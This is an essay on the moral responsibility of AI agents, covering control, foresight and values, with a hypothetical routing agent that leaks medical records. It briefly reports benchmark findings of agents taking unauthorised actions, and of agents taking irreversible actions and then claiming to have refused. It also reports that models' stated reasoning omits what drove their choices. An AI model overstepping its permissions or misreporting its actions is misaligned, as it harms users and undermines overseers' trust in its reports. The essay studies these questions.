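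Research on today's agents mostly concerns whether they respond to reasons. Frank Martela, in a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News, argues that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and execution units have "functional free will". He says they create their own goals, turn them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. Such agents change course when they learn something new about how to reach a goal, which is a weaker ability than changing course because of a reason against the goal or a limit somebody has set on how to pursue it. A courier who takes a side street when the main road is blocked has not shown that he would turn back if he learned the parcel was stolen. Running a particular agent repeatedly, with and without a stated reason or limit of this kind, would reveal more about that agent than a general claim about free will.

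### List's case for free will in AI

Martela builds on a theory by Christian List, whose conditions for holding an agent responsible came up earlier. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts an entity as having free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It sometimes has alternative courses of action to choose from.
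3. Its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

The last condition is close to the check on reasons. A belief or goal makes the difference only if the agent would not take the action without it, and would still take the action with it in other similar circumstances. If the goal of speed controls the routing agent's choice, the agent should stop preferring path A when we remove that goal, and should still prefer path A when we keep the goal but change the patient's surname.

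Unlike Frankfurt, List requires that an agent could have acted otherwise. Martin Luther supposedly told his accusers that he could "do no other", and Dennett took this as a free act without an alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Similarly, a software agent that predictably refuses to delete medical records may be applying a firm prohibition, so its predictability is not evidence that it lacks control.

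List answers determinism by arguing that a system can have alternatives at one level of description and none at another. The routing agent may have only one possible next step when it is described as billions of operations in logic gates. But the description of it as an agent that wants speed and believes both paths are open fits a great many detailed states, some leading to path A and some to path B. List holds that this second kind of description, in terms of goals and beliefs, is the one that matters for choice. Kokko, in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, objects that this leaves an old problem with indeterminism unsolved. If nothing at the level of goals and beliefs settles which path the agent takes, the choice begins to look like an accident.

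To avoid finding free will everywhere, List grants it only where treating a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails this test because it can be fully explained as a mechanical device. List says a chess computer fails too, because a fixed rule that assigns a next move to every position would explain it equally well. Dennett, whose ideas inspired List, had credited the chess computer Deep Blue with its own win. List notes that his argument may be weak if stating the rule requires the computer's measure of a good move, since the explanation may then still involve choice. The test also depends partly on complexity, because List allows that a system too complex for any practicable non-agential explanation could pass. This leaves open whether such a system controls itself or people merely lack a simpler account of it.

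Whether language models have stable beliefs and goals is partly an empirical question. List mentions the worry that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which would be evidence against a settled internal state. As evidence for such a state, he cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found units inside language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. Their findings suggest that a model can represent the world, but don't show that the representation guides an agent's actions.

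List considers free will necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be morally responsible, because moral responsibility also requires moral cognition. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique, argues that his framework is structurally ambiguous about functional autonomy. The critique draws on Kane's work on origination, the question of whether a choice truly begins with the agent.

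Doubts about origination are strongest for systems that somebody designed. Dai thinks the "relevant control" in List and Pettit's conditions needs closer examination for AI. A model that picks its words could at most be responsible for individual passages, not for wider patterns of harm that emerge from many of them. Dai also draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between original and derivative purposes. A computer calculates the payroll only because people use it for that. If someone used the same program to calculate digits of pi, the computer would be doing that instead. Dai argues that even a model trained to follow written principles gets its purpose from the people who wrote them.

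An agent can control what it does even when its purposes come from someone else. A solicitor who carries out a dead client's will pursues the client's purposes, but she still controls how the estate is divided. List compares AI systems to corporations, which can seem like puppets of outside forces, and quotes the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act from their own "reasons-responsive mechanisms". Taylor could answer that the solicitor also has purposes of her own, and that things matter to her. That is a strong point about the software agent's values, but the agent's goals and beliefs could still determine what it does.

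### The obedient employee

A cook is responsible for the soup even though the manager could send him home. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter is a harder case. Suppose Ana, an employee of the network operator, handles the clinic's records in place of the software agent. She knows about the leaks on path A and could easily call the clinic, but she sends the records that way anyway because the instruction says "fastest". Few people would say she had no control over what she did.

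Whether an order excuses someone depends on the part it played in the action. Frankfurt describes three versions of Jones, each of whom has already decided to do something when he receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. The stubborn Jones ignores the threat. The terrified Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. The reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt excuses only the terrified Jones, because he is the only one who acted because of the threat. Ana likewise has some excuse if she obeyed because her manager had frightened her out of thinking about the patients, but the manager's power over her does little to excuse her if she weighed the instruction against the leaks and chose speed.

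A software agent whose code makes it carry out every instruction has no more control than the reservoir program that had to open the gates. An agent that weighs an instruction alongside other reasons, and would refuse or query a sufficiently bad one, has some control even when it obeys. Investigators can't tell which kind of agent they have from one act of obedience, so they should rerun it with an instruction it has good reason to refuse.

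As Sileno and colleagues read Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who processes data for someone else can no longer just follow instructions. They must also ensure that the requested processing complies with the rules. This duty falls on firms and people, not on their programs, but it shows that lawmakers find it natural to hold someone responsible for work done entirely on another's instructions.

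A related doubt is that AI systems mostly act only when people prompt them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that they don't act on their own, and that people should see their agency as part of a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system can make choices once someone prompts it, and loosely compares it to an animal whose agency is dormant while it hibernates. Ana also waits for the clinic's request before acting. Who started the task, who decided how to carry it out, and whether the people supervising it had meaningful human control are separate questions.

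Other people have deeper control over the software agent than over Ana. A manager can change Ana's orders but has little power over what she regards as a reason. A developer can retrain the agent so that it ignores leaks or gives them more weight than anything else. The retrained agent may pass all three checks and respond smoothly to the reasons it now recognises, but the developer will have chosen those reasons and could change them again.

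## Checking what the agent could foresee

Suppose the routing agent switches to path B whenever investigators tell it that path A has leaked patient records, which is good evidence that it controls its choice. But when it sent the clinic's records, nobody had told it about any leaks. Its two-year-old stored record gave both paths a leak rate of 0.1%. Three weeks before the agent sent the records, the network operator's security team had published a notice that put path A's rate at 2%. The agent chose path A, and the records leaked. Whether it is responsible depends on what it knew and what it could have found out.

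### What an agent has to be aware of

Philosophers call this the knowledge condition, or the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with the example of John, who works at a gym. He presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be blameworthy, he may need to be aware of four things: that he is starting the treadmill with Mary on it, that someone could get hurt, that he could leave the button alone, and that hurting her is wrong. The last overlaps with the values condition. The other three concern facts, and a judge can check a program for awareness of each.

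Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must be aware of alternatives to be blameworthy. Neil Levy thinks people are to blame only if they believed they had another option. If the routing agent's map left out path B, Levy's view would excuse the agent for not taking path B, even though it was open. Carolina Sartorio uses a variation on Frankfurt's example of Black and Jones to argue that a person who believes she has no alternative can still be to blame, as long as that belief played no part in her deliberation. On her view, the gap in the map matters only if it affected how the agent chose.

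The awareness that responsibility requires need not amount to knowledge. In an example by Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't strictly know that the powder was poison, but this hardly makes him less guilty. Many philosophers conclude that a true belief is enough, though some require a reasonable belief and others accept even a false one. This makes software easier to judge, because a judge can ask whether a program accurately predicted the outcome without settling whether programs can know anything.

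A harder question is whether the agent must have the belief in mind when it acts. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems to be at fault. Language-model agents can "forget" in a similar way. The model works from the text it currently has, called its context, so a leak warning in a database can't affect its choice until something copies the warning into that text. If the agent normally retrieves such warnings when it plans a route, a missed warning resembles the forgotten allergy. If it has no means of retrieving them, the warning is more like information it never had.

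### Foreseen, foreseeable and merely possible outcomes

An agent foresees an outcome if it predicts it. An outcome is foreseeable if the agent could reasonably have been expected to predict it, whether or not it did. Many other outcomes are possible but not foreseeable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot whose plane crashes after she skips part of her pre-flight checklist. If she thought beforehand that skipping it could cause a crash, she foresaw the crash. Even if the thought never occurred to her, the crash was foreseeable, because the checklist is meant to prevent crashes. The crash then bankrupts the airline. This was possible, but she had no way of foreseeing it, because she had good reason to think the airline was financially sound.

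Some philosophers hold people responsible only for what they actually foresaw, while others include what was foreseeable. Timpe (2018) quotes Peter van Inwagen's remark that nobody would seriously maintain that people can be blamed for all the consequences of their actions. But a case from Manuel Vargas suggests that even foreseeability is too narrow a test. Jeff, a schoolboy, sets out to become a jerk because the jerks in his class are popular with girls. He succeeds, and years later he is rude and inconsiderate when he lays off his employees. Vargas thinks people would naturally blame Jeff for this, though he could not have foreseen the layoffs as a schoolboy.

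John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly at some point, and that this is enough because an agent needs to foresee only the type of consequence. So if the routing agent predicts that strangers may see medical records, it needn't predict that a particular patient's employer will read his diagnosis. The type can't be too broad, though, since "something bad might happen" is true of almost any action.

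The likelihood of the consequence also matters. Michael Zimmerman requires only that the agent believe the consequence has some probability, but most accounts require an increased risk. Increased risk is the better rule for the routing agent, because any transfer over the internet might leak. The agent had a reason to avoid path A only if it could tell that path A was more likely to leak than path B.

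Daniel Miller objects to relying on foreseeability alone, because someone can fail to foresee a foreseeable outcome without being at fault. If blameless ignorance excuses people's actions, it should also excuse the consequences of those actions. A judge who finds that the leak was foreseeable should therefore also ask why the agent didn't foresee it.

### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse unless the mistake was his own fault. It would be his fault if, for example, he had thrown away the gym's booklet without reading it or ignored the warning sign above the button. Holly Smith calls such an act or omission a "benighting act" because it leaves people unaware that what they do later is wrong.

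But John must also be to blame for the benighting act. If he didn't realise the booklet mattered, we have to find an earlier failure that explains this ignorance, and perhaps another before that. Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy argue that this regress can end only when the person did something while consciously believing it was wrong. Such moments are probably rare, so most people who do wrong in ignorance would be blameless. Most philosophers think this conclusion is mistaken, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

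The regress soon leads from a software agent to the people behind it. The routing agent didn't know about the notice because it didn't look for one, and it didn't look because nothing in its training or instructions led it to expect leak rates to change. That was the result of a decision by the people who built or configured it, who may or may not have been at fault. A judge who accepted the regress argument would almost never hold the agent responsible for acting in ignorance, but would hardly ever hold people responsible for it either.

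One reply to the regress is that awareness of a risk is enough for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an action is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if they aren't to blame for being unsure. Suppose the routing agent writes in its log that the leak record is two years old and may be wrong, and then uses it anyway. On this view the agent can be to blame without having decided to do wrong, because it recognised a risk it could have checked.

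William FitzPatrick offers a different reply. His example is Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick holds Potter responsible for his ignorance if it came from vices such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism, and if he could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy objects that Potter sees no reason to change his mind, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. A program can have something like overconfidence, for instance if it reports 99% certainty but is right 80% of the time. Measuring this is useful, but calling it a vice adds little.

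A third reply, the capacity-based view, works better for software. On this view, people are responsible for not knowing something if they had the ability and opportunity to know it and fell short of a standard that applied to them. Investigators don't have to find an original moment of deliberate wrongdoing, and they can test a program's abilities directly, which they can rarely do with someone like Mr Potter.

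### What foresight requires of a program

A program needs an accurate picture of the current situation to foresee what it will cause. *CASEL* (2026), which proposes a layer of software that decides how much scrutiny an agent's actions need, mentions out-of-date information as one source of failure. *PreAct* (2026) describes an agent that guards against out-of-date information when it repeats a task on a computer. It stores a prediction of what the screen should look like after each action and checks it against the live screen before going on. If they differ, it stops replaying the stored steps and works out afresh what to do. The routing agent has no such safeguard and treats a two-year-old figure as current.

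The agent also needs a way to predict what an action will do. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) calls this a forward model and gives the example of a coding agent that changes the structure of a database, where the harm comes one or two steps after the change. Renaming a column may work until the billing program looks for the old name that night and can't find it. An agent that predicts only whether its command will run would not foresee this failure.

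Finally, the program needs to estimate its own uncertainty and consider it together with what it can undo. *CASEL* compares two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If one is a search, the agent can try again, but if the other is an irreversible transfer, the mistake is serious. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by how far they can be reversed, and argues that a task's reversibility depends on the tools involved and is therefore known before the agent starts. If so, an agent that permanently deletes a file could usually have foreseen that the deletion would be permanent.

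### The out-of-date record

The routing agent chose sensibly given the figures it had. A leak costs 1,000 units, so a 0.1% risk on path A has an expected cost of 1 unit. Path B has the same risk plus a delay that costs 5 units, for a total of 6. At the published rate of 2%, path A's expected cost rises to 20 units, while path B's stays at 6. Relying on the old record therefore cost 14 more units on average.

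This gives a rough way to decide whether the agent should have checked. If looking for a notice takes time worth 0.1 units, checking is worthwhile if the chance that the record is out of date in this way exceeds 0.1 ÷ 14, or about 0.7%. For a two-year-old record, the chance is almost certainly higher. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to coding agents, which should run a test only when they expect it to save more than it uses.

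The agent has a good excuse if the security team published the notice after the records had gone, or on a staff page that the agent couldn't open. The same is true if the record was a day old and came from the operator's official source, because even careful agents have to rely on something. The excuse fails if the agent could open the notice, had time to do so and could see the record's date. The agent's role settles some cases in between. For example, a program whose only job is to choose safe routes should look for security notices without being asked.

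Even if the agent has an excuse, somebody else may have been at fault. The operator's staff may have had the job of updating the record, or the developer may have given the agent no way to look for notices. The clinic is the least likely to be at fault, since it had no access to the record. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that before an agent starts, whoever deploys it should set its rules, values and conditions for asking a human, and should afterwards inspect the logs and improve the instructions. The operator could, for example, have told the agent to stop and ask if a leak record was more than 30 days old. The failure was one of specification if nobody wrote that rule, and of compliance if the agent had the rule and ignored it.

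Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who deployed the agent must answer for what it did, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She therefore owes an explanation but isn't necessarily to blame.

### How well agents predict what they will cause

In 2026, several research groups published tests of how well language models predict the effects of actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the most demanding one in *World Agent* (2026). They built simulated worlds with fixed rules, in which other characters and processes kept changing things. At each turn, the model chose an action for one character and, before seeing the result, predicted everything that would change before its next turn. The simulator then computed the actual changes, and a prediction counted as correct only if it named both the right item and its exact new value.

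The score, called F1, is high only if most of the predicted changes occur and most of the actual changes were predicted. A perfect score is 1. Eight models scored between 0.28 and 0.59, and all scored below 0.25 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead. The test used only six worlds and counted changes that the model's character had not caused. The scores therefore show that the models were poor at foreseeing what would happen around them, but they don't separately measure how well the models understood their own actions.

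Another part of the test gave the models only loose descriptions of the rules and no feedback. They scored 0.28 to 0.50 at predicting which rules would take effect, but only 0.03 to 0.15 at predicting the resulting values. This matters for the dispute about types of consequence, because a model may foresee that a tank will overflow without foreseeing how much water will spill. For many harms, foreseeing the type of event is enough.

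Su and colleagues tested side effects more directly. Their coding agent worked on one component of a larger system. Each change passed that component's own tests but could break other programs that depended on the component, and the agent had to list the programs the change would affect. It found 44% of them in artificial systems and 28% in real software libraries. After training on the results of changes the researchers had run, it found 59% in the artificial systems and 50% in the real libraries. It also left fewer programs broken.

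The agent used a small model with 3 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. But they show that suitable training can improve an agent's foresight a good deal, so a lack of foresight is partly its developers' choice. Su and colleagues also found that, when tests took few resources to run, testing every dependent program sometimes worked better than predicting, so an agent with poor foresight can still be careful.

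*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports higher scores for predictions that a model wrote down about what would happen next as it worked at a computer's command line. These predictions were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after further training. In one case, the model with further training correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before looking up where to send their mail, so it changed the list of recipients. The model without that training got the order wrong and ran out of time. The percentages cover only predictions the model chose to make, and only about the next step, so they are compatible with the much lower scores in *World Agent*.

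An agent may also have a source of foresight and not use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator in which they could try out actions before taking them. Many were reluctant to use it, and larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Those that used it often looked at only one possible future or let their own overconfident reasoning override the simulation. An agent that doesn't use a working simulator still has the ability to foresee, so its ignorance looks much like John's ignorance of the booklet.

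An agent's actions are easier to measure than its predictions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something that nobody had authorised, such as contacting the wrong person or changing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. The rate also differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that achieved similar shares of their goals. The benchmark can't show why an agent overstepped. An agent that emails the wrong Maria may have failed to predict who would receive the message, or may have predicted this correctly but misunderstood which Maria the user meant.

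*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act, found that some take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Such an agent can evidently describe the problem after acting. This suggests that it could have recognised the problem beforehand but didn't, though seeing the result may have given it new information.

An agent sometimes fails to foresee a result because of its tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that descriptive labels are common but too coarse to show what a particular call will do. If a tool called "tidy folder" permanently deletes old files and its description doesn't mention this, an agent has a fair excuse the first time it uses the tool, but a much weaker one the second time.

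### Finding out what a particular agent foresaw

A judge needs to know what one agent predicted on one occasion, which benchmark scores don't show because they measure a model's general ability. The judge should start with the log, which shows what the agent read and when. If the security notice appears in the routing agent's log before the transfer, the agent can't claim that it had no access to the information. A failed attempt to open the notice is evidence that the agent tried to read it.

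The log may also contain the agent's reasoning. A line such as "Path A may expose patient data, but it is faster" would be strong evidence of foresight if the agent wrote it before the transfer. A vague warning is much weaker evidence. An agent that writes "this could have unintended consequences" before every command has not foreseen any particular consequence. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) applies a sensible rule to this problem when grading predictions, and marks a prediction wrong if it adds events that the action doesn't cause. If the action is only to walk to a cupboard, a prediction that the agent will also open the cupboard gets no credit.

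Even specific reasoning may not have produced the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cites earlier research on this, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one of that paper's experiments, the researchers arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Another cited paper investigates "epiphenomenal" reasoning, which is written reasoning that accompanies an answer without influencing it. These findings make stated reasoning weaker evidence, because an agent may have used information it never mentioned or mentioned a risk that had no effect on what it did.

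Reruns with one fact changed are better evidence because they don't depend on the agent's own account. They also help to check the agent's control. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses such reruns to test models. The model must answer with one of a few fixed codes, which stand for choices such as one of two actions, a veto or a deferral. The researchers decide the right code in advance, so the model gets no credit for a fluent explanation.

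For the routing agent, investigators could run three versions of the original situation 50 times each. Suppose it takes path A in 48 runs with only the old record, 5 with the notice in its context, and 47 when it could find the notice with one search. The agent can evidently use the information, but it almost never looks for it. A judge would have to decide whether the agent should have looked. If the agent had instead taken path A in 45 runs with the notice in its context, better information wouldn't have helped, and the fault would more likely lie in its predictions or its values.

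Investigators can also stop a restored agent just before it acts and ask it how likely a leak is. This is like asking the pilot whether skipping the checklist was dangerous, which would reveal a belief she held without thinking about it. But the question becomes part of the model's input and may prompt a prediction the agent would not otherwise have made. A good answer therefore shows that the agent could foresee the leak, but not whether it did.

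All this requires a record of the agent's original situation. *Revisable by Design* points out that an agent's beliefs can always be rolled back by cutting its context to an earlier point, but its effects on the outside world often can't be undone. Investigators should therefore rerun the agent on a simulated copy of the network, because a rerun on the real one could leak the records again.

### Whether predicting text can be foresight

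One may object that a language model only predicts text, which is different from foreseeing consequences. A novelist, for example, can write a convincing account of an operation without being able to predict what will happen to a real patient. *Outcome-Aware Agents* argues that language-model agents mostly lack a forward model because they are trained to predict the next piece of text. It adds that current models do badly on formal questions about what would happen if somebody intervened, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that text prediction can capture facts and plausible continuations but doesn't, on its own, reliably connect words with actions and their consequences.

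A defender can reply that foresight depends on what a system does, however it acquired the ability. People use weather programs to decide whether to take an umbrella, even though the programs have never experienced rain. If an agent accurately predicts what its actions will cause, including in unfamiliar situations, and chooses differently because of those predictions, then it has the ability that the three-part test requires. The mail-server case is a small example, since the model's prediction about the server led it to a different action.

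This reply makes the objection testable by experiment, and the results so far support both sides. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the full rules of a world, five of the eight scored between 0.56 and 0.72 at predicting, without feedback, how it would develop. With only loose descriptions, no model scored above 0.15. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on the written rules and haven't mastered how the worlds work. A person new to such a world would also do worse without the rules, so the drop doesn't show that the models lack foresight altogether. It does suggest that a judge should trust an agent's foresight more where someone has written down how things work, as in a well-documented computer network.

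Having a separate prediction module doesn't show that an agent could foresee an outcome either. *Outcome-Aware Agents* reports that one specification of its causal model learned an empty causal graph in every run, meaning it found no links between causes and effects. A judge should consider how accurate the module's predictions were, not what it is called.

### A standard to replace the reasonable person

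Courts deciding whether someone was negligent often ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. This works fairly well because most adults have similar abilities. A program's abilities are much more uneven. The routing agent could read ten thousand security notices before a human colleague finished one, but might not realise that a folder called "Mum's last letters" deserves special care.

A judge could compare the program with a competent human in the same job. This protects the people affected, such as the clinic's patients, who should not be worse off because a program handled their records. But this standard is too low where the program is faster than people, and it may lead the judge to blame the program for missing something it could not have predicted.

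Comparing the program with others of its kind would avoid that unfairness, and benchmarks already provide some of the figures. But the whole group may be bad at the task. If none of eight models can predict a simple world 48 steps ahead, an agent that fails to do so is normal for its kind, but that does little to help anyone who relied on it.

The capacity-based view suggests that it is better to judge the agent itself by what it could have predicted with the information, tools and time it had, if it had made the checks its role requires. Rerunning the program can show most of this. This standard would let developers secure an excuse for a program by building it with less foresight, but the excuse would cover only the program. The human standard is still the right one for deciding whether anybody should have given the program the job, and a company that puts a short-sighted program in charge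 of medical records can't use that short-sightedness as its own excuse.

By this standard, the leak on path A was foreseeable for the routing agent if it could open the notice. Its job was to choose safe routes, it could see the record's age, and the reruns show that it would have used the published figure if it had looked.

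## Checking how the agent values outcomes

Suppose the routing agent reads the security notice before it sends the clinic's records. It knows that path A has a 2% chance of a leak, and it could use path B instead. It may still take path A if it regards a leak as no worse than a short delay. A judge who has checked control and foresight therefore still has to find out how the agent values the outcomes it foresees.

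### Why blame needs values

A program can be blamed for an outcome only if somebody ranks the possible outcomes. If nobody cares whether a library program shelves books from left to right or from right to left, it can't be blamed for either. Sileno and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people assign more moral responsibility for outcomes with greater impact.

The judge's own ranking would be enough for that, as the flooded campsite showed. It takes another argument to show that the agent needs values of its own:

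1. Holding an agent responsible for a harm implies that it should have acted differently because of that harm.
2. An agent can't be expected to do something it is unable to do.
3. A predicted harm can change an agent's choice only if the agent counts the harm as a cost or as a breach of a rule.
4. The agent therefore needs a value structure in which that harm can count.

The second step relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many philosophers accept but some reject. The conclusion is also stricter than the three-part test, which any preferential structure satisfies, even one that does not include the harm in question.

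Human psychopaths are a useful comparison because they can predict harm without seeming to grasp why it matters. A psychopathic con man may know that a widow will lose her house and still be indifferent to her loss. Courts rarely accept psychopathy alone as an insanity defence. Philosophers disagree about whether the courts are right. Neil Levy, for example, has argued that psychopaths aren't morally responsible because they lack the relevant moral knowledge.

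The evidence about what psychopaths understand is mixed. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl reported in 2012 that prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as others at this task when told how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs.

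A language model can explain at length why losing a house is terrible, so it is more like the con man than the reservoir program that ranked only water levels. If we blame the con man because he knew the rules and could have followed them, we have little reason to excuse a program with the same abilities merely because it gave the harm no weight. Excusing him would imply that ranking outcomes is not enough to make a program responsible. The program would also have to appreciate why the harm matters, and philosophers dispute whether that requires consciousness.

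### The forms a value structure can take

Sileno and Zurek point out that an agent needs both values and a procedure for applying them. The simplest value structure is a ranking. The routing agent could rank a fast, private delivery first, a slow, private one second and a leak last. That would be enough if it knew exactly what would happen on each path, but not if it knew only the probabilities. The ranking would be the same whether a leak counted as a loss of 1,000 units or 6, because both are worse than a delay, which counts as a loss of 5. If a leak counted as a loss of 6 units, path A would have an expected loss of only 0.12, against about 5 for path B.

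Numerical weights, called utilities, solve this problem. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out when an agent's preferences allow them. The preferences must be complete, so that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. An agent has the expected utility property if it consistently values gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

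Some designers don't want the agent to trade everything off, so they add absolute prohibitions. "Never send records outside the EU" excludes any path that leaves the EU, however fast it is. Prohibitions on outcomes are harder to apply. An agent that took "never leak a record" literally would send nothing, because both paths carry some risk. A limit of 1% on the leak rate would exclude path A and allow path B, but it would also allow a rate of 0.99% and exclude one of 1.01%, although the two are almost the same.

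The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed another form, value-based argumentation, in 2003. The program stores arguments, which arguments attack which, and the value each argument promotes. It also stores a ranking of the values, which Bench-Capon calls an audience. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

For the routing agent, one argument promotes speed and favours path A because a specialist needs the records this morning. Another promotes privacy and opposes path A because the path leaks. The two attack each other, and each audience accepts the one whose value it ranks higher. A third argument is that the operator has since repaired the leak. Bench-Capon has every audience rank facts above all other values, so this argument, if true, defeats the privacy argument for everyone. The method therefore shows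 whether people disagree about values or about facts. In its basic form it ignores amounts, so for an audience that ranks privacy above speed, a tiny risk to privacy would outweigh a week's delay.

An engineer can read the values of a program built in any of these ways, but language-model agents usually have no component from which their values can be read. Developers shape these agents' behaviour partly by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Sileno and Zurek say that very little is known about the evaluation framework of systems like ChatGPT, and they doubt that imitating human preferences is the best way to achieve moral behaviour.

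### The expected loss on each path

The expected costs of 20 units for path A and 6 for path B are based on the published leak rate and a cost of 1,000 units for a leak. An agent that has the wrong leak rate or gives a leak too little weight will get a different result.

| The agent's figures | Path A | Path B | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% leak rate on A, leak costs 1,000 | 20 | 6 | B |
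| 0.1% leak rate on A, leak costs 1,000 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 2% leak rate on A, leak costs 100 | 2 | 5.1 | A |

An agent with sound values takes path A if it uses the out-of-date leak rate. An agent with the right rate also takes path A if it counts a leak as a loss of only 100 units. At a 2% leak rate, path B has the lower expected loss only if a leak counts as a loss of more than about 263 units.

An agent that gets both figures right still has to deal with the clinic's instruction to take the fastest path. It can take path B or query the instruction first. If a query takes 1 unit of the receptionist's time and the clinic agrees to path B, the total is 7 units, 13 less than path A. Querying is better than just taking path B if the agent considers overriding an instruction without permission worse than using 1 unit of the receptionist's time.

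Sileno and colleagues argue, however, that privacy depends on many norms that vary with context, and that nobody can translate these directly into an optimisation task. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, what it contains and why it is sent. A patient who consents to the use of her biometric data in health research has not consented to its use in marketing. Likewise, a leak to another hospital is less serious than a leak to the patient's employer. The agent could store a different penalty for each recipient, but somebody would first have to judge that the recipient matters, because the agent can't get that judgement from the calculation.

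### Applying a framework and deliberating about it

Sileno and Zurek divide evaluation into two levels. At the basic level, an agent applies an existing framework, which specifies what to evaluate (performances, outcomes or intentions), by which criteria and procedure, and when a result is acceptable. The routing agent works at this level when it compares the two paths and takes the one with the lower expected cost.

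At the meta-level, someone decides what the framework should contain. They might ask why a leak should count for 1,000 units and not 200, or whether the agent should consider only outcomes or also whether somebody meant to expose the records. Ethics and jurisprudence mostly deal with questions like these. Sileno and Zurek use the term "controlled configuration" for a setup in which the machine works at the basic level and a designer works at the meta-level. They hold that such a device has some capacity for moral reasoning but is not a moral agent, because a moral agent works fully at both levels. The setup also makes it clear that people have chosen "whose morality a device will use".

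People rarely revise their moral framework during an ordinary working day. A nurse may apply the same triage scale to every patient on her shift and still be able to object to it at the next staff meeting. The requirement is therefore more plausible if an agent only needs to be able to deliberate at the meta-level, not to do so constantly. Language-model agents are harder to classify. One of them can write a good argument that patients' privacy should count for more, but if its later choices stay the same, it has only commented on its values without changing them. If it can store the conclusion in its own standing instructions and follow it next time, it can do part of the designer's work of setting its values.

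Sileno and Zurek in effect leave open whether a machine could ever have a framework of its own. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues, much as Dai does, that the goals and values of AI systems come from their designers. Popa's example is an app that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Overestimating the risk makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa concludes that such systems can have some agency but not moral responsibility, and traces the app's failures to the designers and perhaps to the doctors who thought it suited the patient.

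The origin of a value cannot settle the matter alone, since children acquire many of their values from their parents. Popa replies that living things have goals, such as survival, that nobody set for them, whereas people build AI systems to solve their own problems. This argument is strongest for systems that have only the values their designers intended, and some evidence suggests that language models have acquired others.

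### Whose values the agent should use

Of the 1,000 units lost in a leak, the clinic might bear 100, in fines and lost custom, and the patients 900. An agent that counts only its user's losses uses the figures in the last row of the table and takes path A, while one that counts everybody's losses takes path B. The network operator might count only the customers it would lose and reach another figure.

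People outside the transaction often have the most to lose. Sileno and colleagues describe software that helps a recruiter choose between candidates. The recruiter is the user, but the decision also affects the candidate, rival candidates and their families. They also mention critics who argue that companies' risk analysis is not neutral because it serves competition for profit. A company can assess risks carefully and still leave out every loss to others.

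Sileno and colleagues want each agent to assess requests for itself, but they don't specify what it should do when people's directives conflict. A workable rule is for the agent to treat the law and the rights of third parties as limits, and to follow the user's preferences within them. The clinic could then decide how much of its own money to spend on speed, but it couldn't accept a high risk of exposing patients just to save a few minutes.

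Mazeika and colleagues tried to base a model's values on a wider group of people. They used US census data to create profiles of citizens, simulated an assembly of them, and retrained a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it wasn't trained on. But the citizens were simulated, so they could not object if they were misrepresented. An American sample also has no special authority over patients at a European clinic.

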